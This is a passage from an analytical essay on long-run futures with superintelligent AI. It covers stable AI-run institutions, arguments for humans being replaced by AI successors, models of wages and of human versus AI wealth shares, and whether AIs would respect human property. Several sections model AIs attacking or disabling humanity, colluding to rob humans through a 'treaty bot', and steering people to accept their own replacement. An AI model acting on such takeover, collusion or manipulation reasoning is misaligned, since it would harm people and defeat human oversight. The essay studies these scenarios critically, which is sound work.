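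An AI's goals might change as it keeps learning, even if its original mind is stored perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that, for big decisions, the institution start fresh copies of the original mind, give each copy the evidence in a different order, and see whether they agree. Versions that had learned little could supervise those that had learned a lot. If some argument kept changing the copies' values, a cautious institution could prevent its AIs from ever encountering it, or even ban philosophy.

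An institution could still lose to a rival. Past governments have fallen to invasion, rebellion, new technology and the deaths of their leaders. But an institution with unchallenged military and economic power would face no invasion, and its AI soldiers and officials would not defect. AIs would probably outnumber people, so it could use them to watch everybody, though it might only need to prevent weapons of mass destruction, rival powers and unauthorised departures into space.

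These claims are about what is feasible, not what will happen. They depend on two assumptions, that people can align AIs of roughly human ability and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and arm the institution. The first is less demanding than it sounds, because a dominant institution could use slow, expensive alignment methods without worrying about competitors. The second is very demanding, although the institution could start out modestly stable and become more stable over centuries.

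Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are least sure that value drift can be prevented, because they can't rule out every way values might change. They also accept that all institutions that think hard about ethics might converge on similar values, in which case only institutions that refused to do so could lock in any values they liked. A clever computer attack might do worldwide damage to a highly centralised system, and an alien civilisation might be stronger. Even so, leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

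Some evidence suggests that removing old causes of change, such as ageing, would matter less than one might expect. An analysis by Anders Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. But the analysis is based on dictators who depended on human soldiers and had foreign enemies.

Stability can preserve human influence. An institution could prevent revolutions but still allow elections, resisting every change except those that people vote for. This would lock in their power to dismiss the AI. In the valley, the herders' great-grandchildren would do much better with a permanent right of appeal than if they were always governed by one theory of what is good for them.

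### Willing replacement

Some writers would accept a future with no humans left to make decisions. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, which would inherit our culture without our genes and eventually outgrow us.

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. He has argued that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. He reasons that no organisation can decide on behalf of humanity, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and then build superintelligence, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most resources and power.

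Davis doubts the last step, pointing out that elephants' much bigger brains haven't given them much power over mice. The comparison seems weak when applied to machines that can plan and build factories, but it shows that the step needs an argument. Even if all four steps are right, it follows only that succession is likely, not that it is good. People who can't prevent succession may still be able to delay it or bargain over what they keep.

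Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, has argued that succession would be good. As Goertzel describes his view, if our successors are more intelligent, more creative and perhaps more conscious and loving than we are, we have no reason to regret our disappearance. De Garis doesn't think people could avoid the choice by merging with machines. He estimates that a grain of sand could in principle compute far more than all of humanity does now, so the human part of a merged mind would soon be negligible.

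The argument depends a lot on that "perhaps". Bostrom warned that a civilisation could be full of technological marvels but have nobody in it who feels anything, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If the successors were like that, humans would have given up everything for no one's benefit. Talking to the successors would not settle whether they feel anything, because a system trained on human writing could describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one. Researchers don't agree on a test, which is a strong reason to avoid an irreversible handover until they do.

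If the successors were certain to be conscious and happy, that would be a good reason to create them, but not a reason for humans to disappear. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so the successors could have nearly everything and leave people where they are. De Garis would need to show that humans are worth less than whatever the machines could do with the small share of resources left to humans, and many people who like the idea of worthy successors would not go that far.

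Sutton himself says in his first step that nobody can speak for all of humanity, so nobody can consent to replacement on everyone's behalf. A large majority might choose to have no more children and leave the world to machines, but their choice would not entitle anyone to remove the people who refused. A peaceful replacement would therefore either take a very long time or leave some humans in place, with whatever land and energy they needed.

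People might also come to accept succession because AIs steered them towards it. Conn describes the AIs in the descendants scenario as "making us view them as our worthy descendants", which could mean behaving well or running an effective persuasion campaign. AI tutors could, without lying, bring up a generation that found succession natural and even overdue. Davis avoids this problem by consulting only people who have already died, but they can't consent to anything new.

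Yudkowsky's method would not remove the problem. An AI could report that people would welcome their own replacement if they knew more and thought faster. The report might be true, but the AI would have an interest in the answer, and the people concerned could not test it. Their agreement would be better evidence if they gave it while they could still refuse, after advice from someone with nothing to gain.

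## How large a share of wealth humans would hold

If superintelligences respected property, they would pay their debts, honour existing shareholdings and never take anything by force or fraud. Whether they would do so is a separate question. If they did, ownership would give people influence that didn't depend on an AI's goals or on who commanded it. Someone who owned half the world's power stations, for example, would have some say over electricity. How much influence people had would depend on how much they continued to own. Many people today own almost nothing and live on their wages.

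### Wages when machines can do the work

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, treat all work as a collection of small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a level of complexity that rises each year.

Wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment in machines. Automation crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce and eventually lowers wages. Investment in machines raises wages, because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable when everything else is plentiful. In one example with a lot of capital, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent before machines can do 91 per cent. From then on, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

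Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of the race:

| Scenario | What machines come to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, so never all of them | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
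| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but never all of them | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows 18 per cent a year. Wages stay flat after the collapse, at a little over a third of their starting level when calculated from the paper's starting values, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. This result depends mainly on the assumption that the complexity of human work has an upper limit. If it has none, and automation doesn't outpace investment, wages can rise forever. But superintelligence, as defined here, outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, so the scenarios with a limit seem more relevant, unless people choose to keep some jobs for themselves, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh suggest.

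Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do any job with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a "bottleneck" because the economy can't keep growing without more and more of it. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is desirable but not essential to growth. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people, while people may keep some of the rest because replacing them isn't worth the computing power.

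This caps wages, since nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. Wages stay above zero because the computer has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy. At the top of Restrepo's range for the human brain, 10¹⁸ operations a second, eight billion brains perform about 10²⁸. He cites an estimate that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Wages would then make up less than a trillionth of a trillionth of all income.

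Labour could keep a substantial share of income for years after somebody builds an AI that can do every job. Restrepo puts the capacity of today's computers at 10²¹ operations per second, which equals only a thousand human brains at 10¹⁸ each. That capacity would have to double about 23 times to match eight billion people.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did in an economy with no computing power. He argues that they could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce, so the market must be paying them at least that much. Korinek and Suh's starting point looks more like the present, because their workers already have plenty of machines to help them, and much of a modern wage comes from that help. In their model too, wages after full automation equal what people would earn if machines could do nothing, so the two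 results are compatible even though they seem to conflict.

Comparative advantage might still leave people with useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* reports that Séb Krier of DeepMind, who built a tool to illustrate the principle, accepts that it isn't enough for humans to flourish.

A preference for human work might do more for humans' share of wealth. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) describes people who value machine-made goods much more than anything human workers can offer, but who eventually have enough of those goods. Someone with a warehouse full of luxuries would then prefer a ticket to a concert by human performers to a second warehouse. Spending on performers could grow until it made up nearly the whole economy.

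The economist Philip Trammell, who wrote the essay, doubts that this would last. People have limited time, and they may enjoy other things far more than an hour with a human band. Machines would also keep inventing new things to want. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, though it tastes much the same, because companies came up with so many alternatives. Even if he is wrong and people spend lavishly on concerts, most of the money might go to a few thousand stars.

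### Which humans would own the capital

As wages lose importance, what people own matters more, and ownership is very unequal. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) discuss the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When rich people bought more hammers, there were too few workers to use them all, so hammers became less useful and wages rose. Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this check on the concentration of wealth.

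Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 if everyone has the same to 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate it is over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of those shares and the poorer half own 1 per cent. If nearly all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think income inequality could settle at something like 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

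Homeowners probably wouldn't do much better than this, because most of the value of a typical house comes from the building or from being near other people, and neither would be much use to a robot factory. For the price of a median American house, one can buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Differences in saving and returns would widen inequality over time. Some of the fastest-growing companies are private, so most people can't buy their shares. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to end up with the people who start out richest, save the most and restrict what their heirs can do with the money, unless governments redistribute it, for instance through a global tax on capital.

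In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects to the assumption that capital's share of income would approach 100 per cent. It could rise to 70 or 80 per cent and stop there. For it to approach 100 per cent while people's work still had some value, investors would have to keep finding it worthwhile to build more machines, however many there already were. They want a return of perhaps 3 per cent a year for waiting to spend their money, and AI hardware might lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better models come out. New machines would therefore always have to earn at least 33 per cent of their cost a year.

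That condition is demanding, but some models meet it. Korinek and Suh assume that capital keeps yielding 50 per cent a year once machines can do everything. Raising their combined allowance for discounting and depreciation from 14 to 33 per cent slows long-run growth from 18 to 8.5 per cent but doesn't stop it. But when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as land, investment eventually stops and labour keeps a small share of income, as Albrecht suggests. Wages still fall to what a machine earns. Albrecht seems right that a labour share of zero is an edge case, but a small share wouldn't feel very different to most workers.

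### How a gap in growth adds up

Trammell and Patel divide the world's wealth among humans. A commenter on their essay replied that AIs would probably own the capital, leaving people with a share of roughly zero. The blogger Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people making economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, and the assumption that humans will own the wealth is a good example.

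Suppose AIs can own things. Let *H* be the total wealth of humans, *A* the total wealth of AIs, and *d* the gap between their growth rates. If AI wealth grows faster by *d* each year, then after *t* years

*H*(*t*) / *A*(*t*) = [*H*(0) / *A*(0)] × e^(−*dt*)

If humans start with 90 per cent of wealth, the ratio of their wealth to the rest is 9. If the rest grows faster by 5 percentage points a year, the ratio falls to 9 × e^(−2.5), or 0.74, after 50 years, and humans hold about 42 per cent. After 100 years, they hold about 6 per cent.

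| Gap in growth (*d*) | Human share after 50 years | After 100 years | Years until humans hold half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | Never |
| 1% | 85% | 77% | 220 |
| 5% | 42% | 6% | 44 |
| 20% | 0.04% | Almost nothing | 11 |

The share of wealth that humans eventually hold depends more on the gap between the growth rates of their wealth and all other wealth than on the share they start with. If humans began with 99 per cent and other wealth grew faster by 5 percentage points a year, their share would still fall to half after about 92 years.

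Humans' share of wealth could shrink without anyone getting poorer. If human wealth grew 10 per cent a year and AI wealth 15 per cent, after a century people would be about 22,000 times richer but would hold 6 per cent of all wealth.

### Why human wealth might fall behind

Wealth grows by what it earns minus what its owner spends. Suppose everyone's investments earn 10 per cent a year before costs. Suppose also that AIs reinvest everything, while people spend 3 per cent of their wealth each year and lose 1 per cent to fees and another 1 per cent to worse information. Human wealth would then grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than AI wealth.

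AIs might spend too, since running computers costs money and an AI may want something now. But the AIs that saved the most would gradually come to hold most AI wealth, so the overall gap between AIs and humans would move towards the gap between those AIs and humans. Human spending might also fall as a fraction of wealth, because someone whose fortune has grown a hundredfold may struggle to spend 3 per cent of it every year.

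Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, expects the human share to shrink quickly even if the rule of law holds and nobody starts a war. He compares human owners to the landowning aristocrats of the early industrial revolution, who held most of the capital and dominated politics. The aristocrats should have been ideally placed to finance the new factories and railways, but within a century or two they were minor players at best.

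During the Industrial Revolution, factories became a more important kind of capital than land. Much of the growth went to newcomers, who often started with one factory and a small loan and reinvested their profits. Landowners knew what a field was worth to a farmer but not to a mill owner, so they rented it out for too little and the mill owner kept the difference. Millidge thinks AIs would have the same advantage over human investors, who would find it hard to value new kinds of assets such as AI systems. He expects people to own a shrinking share of total wealth, but not to become poor.

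Millidge argues that even a small leak of new wealth to AIs would dilute human owners until their share was negligible. That is true eventually, but how quickly it happens depends heavily on the size of the leak. Suppose people start with all the wealth, a fixed fraction of the gains on their wealth leaks to AIs, and AIs keep all their own gains. By the time the economy has grown a thousandfold, people would hold 93 per cent of the total if the leak were 1 per cent, half if it were 10 per cent, and 3 per cent if it were 50 per cent. Millidge guesses that existing owners have historically kept less than half of new value, which would correspond to a leak of more than 50 per cent.

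The main weakness of the comparison is that the mill owners were people. Wealth moved from one group of humans to another, so the human share stayed at 100 per cent. To take the place of the mill owners, AIs would have to work for themselves, and Millidge himself sees little economic reason for companies to build AIs like that. A company that sells investment advice wants a system that makes money for its customers or for the company.

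AI managers that work for people could remove much of the gap. A human investor with a good AI manager wouldn't need to understand the new assets, and competition between managers could keep fees low. In the long run, Trammell and Patel expect investors with the same budget for advice to get equally good advice from AI. Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, are even simpler. If AIs and people all held the same fund, they would earn the same return whatever the AIs knew.

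An index fund can only buy what is for sale, though, so it would miss private companies owned by their founders, and new industries tend to start with such companies. Large public companies sometimes own stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI, so ordinary investors get some of this growth indirectly. Whether they got enough of it would depend partly on how much outside money new AI companies needed, because a company that could grow from its own profits would have no reason to sell shares.

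### If AI systems own nothing

If AIs never become legal persons, they can't own anything, so the formula doesn't apply. Humans would own all wealth, however fast the number of AIs grows.

People who own all the stock in every company can still leave every decision to AI managers, so the share of wealth humans hold does not determine who manages it. Millidge points out that managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and care more about it than investors who own a little of everything. Index funds would help people keep their share of wealth but make it harder for them to use it to influence companies, because someone who owns a tiny part of 5,000 companies is unlikely to study the accounts of any of them.

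Some wealth might also be human-owned only in name. Trammell and Patel expect a growing share of income to go to trusts and charitable foundations, especially those that commit to spending slowly. If a foundation had AI trustees and a purpose set a century earlier, no living person could spend or redirect its wealth. That wealth would still count as human-owned if the only other category were "owned by AI", because no AI would own it.

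People might have more influence if they owned 42 per cent of the world's wealth, understood their investments and could replace the managers than if they owned all of it only on paper.

### Whether early shares would last

Knowing who was rich a thousand years ago tells us very little about who is rich now. Paul Christiano has argued that AI could make the distribution of wealth last longer.

He starts with a simple model in which whoever controls resources this year controls what those resources produce next year. Gradually, people who save more pull ahead of people who save less, until the most patient hold nearly everything. After that, the shares stop changing, and anyone who holds 1 per cent keeps it for a very long time.

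History hasn't gone like this, and Christiano thinks the main reason is that people have always been the most important resource. Even someone who controlled much of the world had little control over what the next generation would want or do. Machines are different because their owners can design them and pass them on. If machines replace human labour, the simple model might become fairly accurate, and how wealth is divided soon afterwards could matter for a very long time. Christiano considers this plausible but far from certain, and he worries that machines with alien values might be among the early winners.

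Christiano's argument is compatible with Millidge's if shares change sharply during the transition and then stay fixed. With a 20 per cent gap in annual returns for ten years and none afterwards, the human share would fall from 90 to 55 per cent and stay there, because humans earning the same return as the AIs would not regain any of the lost share. If the transition would go roughly this way, people who want to protect the human share should worry much more about the first decade than about the following thousand years.

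The blogger L Rudolf L is more concerned with what happens to individuals. He argues that it is surprisingly hard to buy talent with money at present. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. Brilliant people are rare and hard to recognise, and many don't care much about money. AI would remove all three difficulties, because anyone who could pay for the computers could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as they liked.

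Talented people without money would then lose their main way of getting ahead. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about entrepreneurs, who currently keep the biggest new fortunes from going entirely to people who are already the richest. Once machines do the entrepreneurs' work, the new fortunes go to the machines' owners. L Rudolf L accepts that today's AI helps small teams compete and that governments might pay everyone a generous basic income, but he fears a comfortable society in which nobody's position ever changes. He notes that large reductions in inequality have mostly come from war, revolution, plague or the collapse of a state.

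If the wealth ranking among people stayed fixed, that wouldn't in itself reduce humanity's share of wealth, and it might even protect it. A few billionaires who saved nearly everything could keep pace with AIs, while billions of people who spent part of their wealth each year would fall behind. Redistribution would give more people a say in how humans use their wealth, but it could leave humans with a smaller share of the total. I know of no easy way to avoid this tradeoff, though spreading ownership while limiting how fast people can sell would help both to widen that say and to protect humanity's share.

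### Land and energy

Land and the sunlight reaching the Earth are limited, however many machines are built. Korinek and Suh find that resources in fixed supply leave workers worse off. If 10 per cent of income goes to the owners of such resources, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, because investment can no longer keep up with automation.

Workers would feel this most when they paid for the scarce resource itself. In the same model, once an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine, a tenfold increase in the combined number of machines and workers lowers wages by about a fifth measured in ordinary goods, and by nine-tenths measured in land. Restrepo's proof that workers would be no worse off also fails if land or energy is scarce, because his zone without AGI would have to compete for them. He replies that AGI would help to expand the supply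 of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise, though the second point is reassuring mainly for people who collect rent.

Landowners, who at first would all be humans or human institutions, might do very well, because nobody can dilute their holdings by creating more land, as newcomers can by building more factories. But they could easily sell too early. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today and think the share could stay low for a long time, though it would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. A family that sold its pasture for $920 an acre before then could probably never afford to buy it back.

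If humans held 6 per cent of all wealth and spent it in the same proportions as AIs, they would get about 6 per cent of the Earth's surface, however rich they were in absolute terms. That is roughly twice the area farmers now use for crops, and it would feed everyone if people shared it equally. If they divided it as Americans divide their shares in public companies, the poorer half of humanity would get 0.06 per cent of the surface, an area about the size of Italy. The poorer half would spend a larger share of their money on food than AIs would, so they would get somewhat more land than that, but four billion people would need far more to feed themselves.

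## Whether AI systems would respect human property

In Tegmark's libertarian utopia, superintelligences that could take people's land pay rent for it instead. A deed protects an owner only if others respect it or somebody stronger enforces it, so the scenario requires that the superintelligences have some reason not to take human property.

There are two main arguments that AI systems would respect human property. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AIs would gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would leave even useless people alone, for fear of being robbed next themselves. Salib is a law professor, Goldstein is a philosopher, and Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. All three think people would be safer if AIs could own property too.

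### Trade instead of war

At present an AI is its developer's property, and the developer may delete or retrain it at will. An AI whose goals differ from its developer's therefore has a lot to lose. Courts and police would back the developer, so the AI might be safe only if it disabled humanity as a whole. People who understood this would have reason to strike before it did. Salib and Goldstein model the standoff as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it:

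| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein invented the numbers, and only their order matters here. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Attacking is better for AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

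A treaty would not solve this problem, because after a successful takeover no court would be left to punish the side that broke it. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help either, since an AI that already expects its developer to delete it has little more to lose. A law against deleting AIs looks more promising. If it raised what obedient AIs get to 1,500 and left 3,500 for the people who exploit them, AIs would rather obey than fight. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such bargain exists. AIs need at least 1,000 to stay peaceful, which leaves people with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring the AIs. People would also be tempted to repeal a law that cost them money every day.

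Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them. An AI could then sell a hospital a vaccine in return for computing time. Without courts, each sale would be a small prisoner's dilemma, because the buyer does best by taking the vaccine and not paying. A court removes that temptation by making anyone who cheats pay. In the model, each side gets 3 from a sale that both carry out, 2 if one of them defaults and 1 if both do. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from getting good terms by threatening to wreck the AI.

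A gain of 3 is tiny next to 5,000, but an attack can happen only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 sales each side has 5,001, and the game looks different:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Trade seems to discourage violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other, and an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But these were groups of people with similar abilities, who would go on needing each other.

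### How long the trade would have to last

War is still a stable outcome in the new table. An AI that expects humans to attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade makes peace worthwhile, but each side must also believe that the other wants peace. Legal rights might help create this belief. In episode *44* of AXRP (2025), a podcast about AI risk, Salib said that how AIs treat people will depend to a significant extent on how people treat AIs. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* adds that rights would reduce the risk of AIs deceiving and manipulating people.

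Trade also has to be likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting future gains for less than present ones) and say that including it would generally just raise the number of sales required. This is right only if the discount is very small. If every sale has a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the expected number of sales is 1,000 and the expected total gain is 3,000, so attacking, which gains 5,000, is better. Trade wins only if the chance is below 0.06 per cent. The numbers are invented, so nobody can say whether real trade would pass this test, but the gain from seizing everything could be very large compared with anything people could sell to a superintelligence.

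Peace would be harder to keep if both sides knew when human work would lose its value. If AIs knew that it would become worthless in 2060, they would have no reason to keep the peace after that. People would see this coming and want to attack in 2059, AIs would want to attack before that, and so on back to the present. Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game with no fixed end, so it holds only if people stay useful to AIs for as long as anyone can foresee.

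They think comparative advantage could keep people useful even when AIs are better at everything, provided AIs are short of something people don't need. An AI short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers and pay them in vaccine formulas and energy. An AI short of energy would rather do the work itself and "let humans starve in the dark". An AI that wanted to expand as fast as possible would probably run short of energy or land eventually, and people need both.

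The argument may not apply to superintelligence, because the game is about AIs of "moderate" power, which might beat humanity but might also lose. Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs able to overpower people reliably may not need anything from them. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their abilities secret, because sudden gains in AI power would upset the balance. Their proposal is therefore more useful for the years before superintelligence. Its benefits could last longer if AIs came to rely on property law during those years, and Assadi offers reasons why they might.

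### The fear of being next

Assadi allows for people who do no useful work and live on what they own. An AI that runs warehouses might have saved a fortune in shares. If newer AIs run warehouses better in ten years, it too will live on its savings. If AIs rob people for being useless, the warehouse AI will have helped establish a rule that threatens those savings. An AI that never expects to become obsolete may still depend on suppliers that expect to, and they will work and invest less if they think they might lose everything.

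On this account, AIs keep to the rules of property because each expects the others to. They don't have to like people, share their values or fear their armies. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips, which might get it more of them than a risky revolution would.

If AIs could demand wages, developers would also have a commercial reason to align them, because only an aligned AI would choose to repay its training costs. Daniel Filan interviewed Assadi in February 2026 for episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, and objected that a developer who could make an AI hand over its wages could probably make it do anything else, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the first AIs may well be easy to align, but that AIs' values will drift over time, and he wants property law to be already protecting people when that happens.

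Filan's main objection was that AIs could rob only those who do nothing useful. Assadi has a good answer to this, because the warehouse AI will eventually be one of them. His answer is weaker if AIs rob only humans. He argues that most natural divisions don't lead to war, and that people would make this one more dangerous by keeping AIs as property, since slave revolts have led to massacres of free people. Even if he is right, an obsolete AI can't become a human, so a rule that only AIs may own things would frighten it only if it expected whoever made the rule to make a later one excluding obsolete AIs.

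Such rules sometimes spread. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who supported Hitler at first but became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. AIs would have more reason to worry about a rule against humans if the boundary between humans and AIs were similarly blurred. The cyborgs and uploads in Tegmark's scenario might protect ordinary people, because nobody could be sure which group they belonged to.

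AIs would have less to fear if engineers could keep upgrading them. Filan thinks this will probably be easier for AIs than for people, because engineers can design AIs to be upgraded, which evolution did not do for brains. Assadi answered that people might get upgrades too, especially as digital copies, and that changing fashions could make even a perfectly engineered AI obsolete. The point about fashions seems weak, since an AI with savings could presumably pay to learn the new fashion.

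Filan also imagined AIs that could never become obsolete and did 60 per cent of all work, while weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike if the stronger ones robbed people. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run more copies of themselves, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers, and that the economy may always need small, cheap AIs for simple jobs.

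A rough calculation shows how afraid AIs would have to be. Suppose that people own a share *s* of all wealth, that AIs could take it without a fight, and that each AI would get a part in proportion to what it already has. Let *q* be the chance that the precedent later costs an AI everything. AIs as a whole would go from owning 1 − *s* of the world's wealth to owning all of it, so robbery pays on average only if

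1 − *q* > 1 − *s*, or *q* < *s*

If people owned 6 per cent of everything, a risk above 6 per cent of losing everything would deter AIs from seizing it. If people owned a millionth, a risk above one in a million would be enough. So as people's share shrank, they would lose influence, but AIs would also have less reason to rob them. The danger would be greatest early on, when people still owned most things and would have to rely on being useful or hard to defeat. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting and the damage to investment, both of which would protect people further. It also treats all wealth as alike, though AIs might particularly want the land that people hold.

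### Whether AIs could rob humans alone

People eat pigs without worrying that a stronger species will follow their example, so Filan doubted that AIs would worry about setting an example either. Assadi answered that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from the researcher Katja Grace. He added that pigs don't respect anyone's right to life, and that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs will know that more AIs are coming. But people who work on AI risk do think about this, and Filan believes that more of them are vegetarian than in the general population, though not a majority. This is an informal impression of a small group, but it is directly relevant to Assadi's suggestion that expecting more powerful successors changes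 behaviour, and it doesn't support that suggestion.

Assadi also compares Amazon with an ice cream seller on a beach. The seller may never understand Amazon's corporate structures or software, yet Amazon doesn't rob him. But Amazon operates under governments that would stop it. The weaker side can be safe despite a huge gap in ability if a law binds both sides, but only other superintelligences could enforce such a law against a superintelligence.

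AIs that coordinated much better than people might agree to rob only humans. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI to enforce the agreement, and then none of them would need to fear that robbing humans would set a precedent for robbing AIs. Assadi doubts it would be so easy, because even fully rational parties can fail to reach a deal when they hide their strengths or can't bind their future selves, and one of the builders could put a back door in the treaty bot.

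AIs also would not necessarily rob people even if AIs as a group would gain from it. The first to act would take most of the risk for only part of the gain, and would have to trust the others to join in. This argument is good if the AIs have different goals, but much weaker if they are copies of one model, which Salib and Goldstein say could act as a single decision-maker if their goals were identical and they were able to coordinate. Hundreds of OpenAI agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, though they had no property of their own to lose.

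### What carries over from history

Alaska's non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion, according to Assadi, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks they hold back mainly because they fear what would happen to property in general. AIs could have the same fear. But Alaskans are also protected because they work, own guns and have relatives in other states, and because other Americans can easily imagine living in Alaska. Idle humans among superintelligences would have few of these protections.

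Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called war communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, Assadi told AXRP, though a civil war was also going on. People stop producing when they expect to lose the results, and that lesson carries over to AI systems. But the people the Bolsheviks robbed ran factories and grew grain, so the lesson may not protect human property if humans no longer do such work.

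Postwar Japan is a better guide to what happens when a government takes property from people who live off rent. The Japanese government made absentee landlords sell their land at prices that inflation soon made almost worthless, and passed the land to the tenants who farmed it. The economy then grew quickly for decades. The landlords kept their other property, so this was far from total expropriation. But it suggests that a government can single out idle owners without frightening everyone else.

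Assadi also points out that conquerors rarely take everything. Spain made Aztec royals into nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The Mongols reportedly planned to turn conquered China into pasture until an adviser suggested taxing the inhabitants instead. The conquered people in all these cases were useful to their new rulers, as administrators or taxpayers, so the cases support Salib and Goldstein better than they support Assadi.

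The Cherokees adopted modern farming and an American-style government, and made treaties with the United States. Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them anyway. Assadi thinks the expulsion was a mistake even in selfish terms, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises. He may be right, but the United States kept the land and prospered, so the stronger side can easily survive such a mistake.

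Assadi thinks Thomas Jefferson's alternative was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. Jefferson wanted tribes to take up modern farming and then give up the land they no longer needed, in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. By Assadi's rough estimate, they would have kept a tenth of their land. An argument that AIs won't take everything therefore still allows for their taking 90 per cent.

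Filan worried that a single lapse could start a chain reaction, and suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to seize people's property. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one tried would be about 39 per cent. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but thought AIs might police one another to protect the system.

Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi knows of in which taking everything was rational for the stronger side. British settlers killed many of the island's Aboriginal people in the early nineteenth century and took their land. Most of the survivors ended up on Flinders Island, where many more died. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology, the lack of a shared legal system and the absence of any authority to negotiate with. He notes that some of the evidence about Tasmanian technology is disputed. Aboriginal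 Tasmanians still live there. Assadi expects AIs to join human institutions while the gap between them and humans is still small. If he is right, AIs and humans would share a legal system, unlike the two sides in Tasmania, but there would eventually be a similar gap in power.

The French nobility shared a legal system with the people who dispossessed them. In August 1789 the National Assembly abolished many of the nobles' feudal rights and also declared property inviolable and sacred. Later revolutionary governments cancelled the remaining feudal dues without compensation and seized the estates of nobles who had fled, although many who stayed kept their land. A new ruling group can decide that some holdings were never legitimate property while still protecting its own, and AIs could do the same. Governments also rejected existing property claims, for a far better reason, when they abolished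 slavery. Giving AIs property rights would again cancel existing claims, since developers would lose ownership of the AIs they had built.

### Losing property without theft

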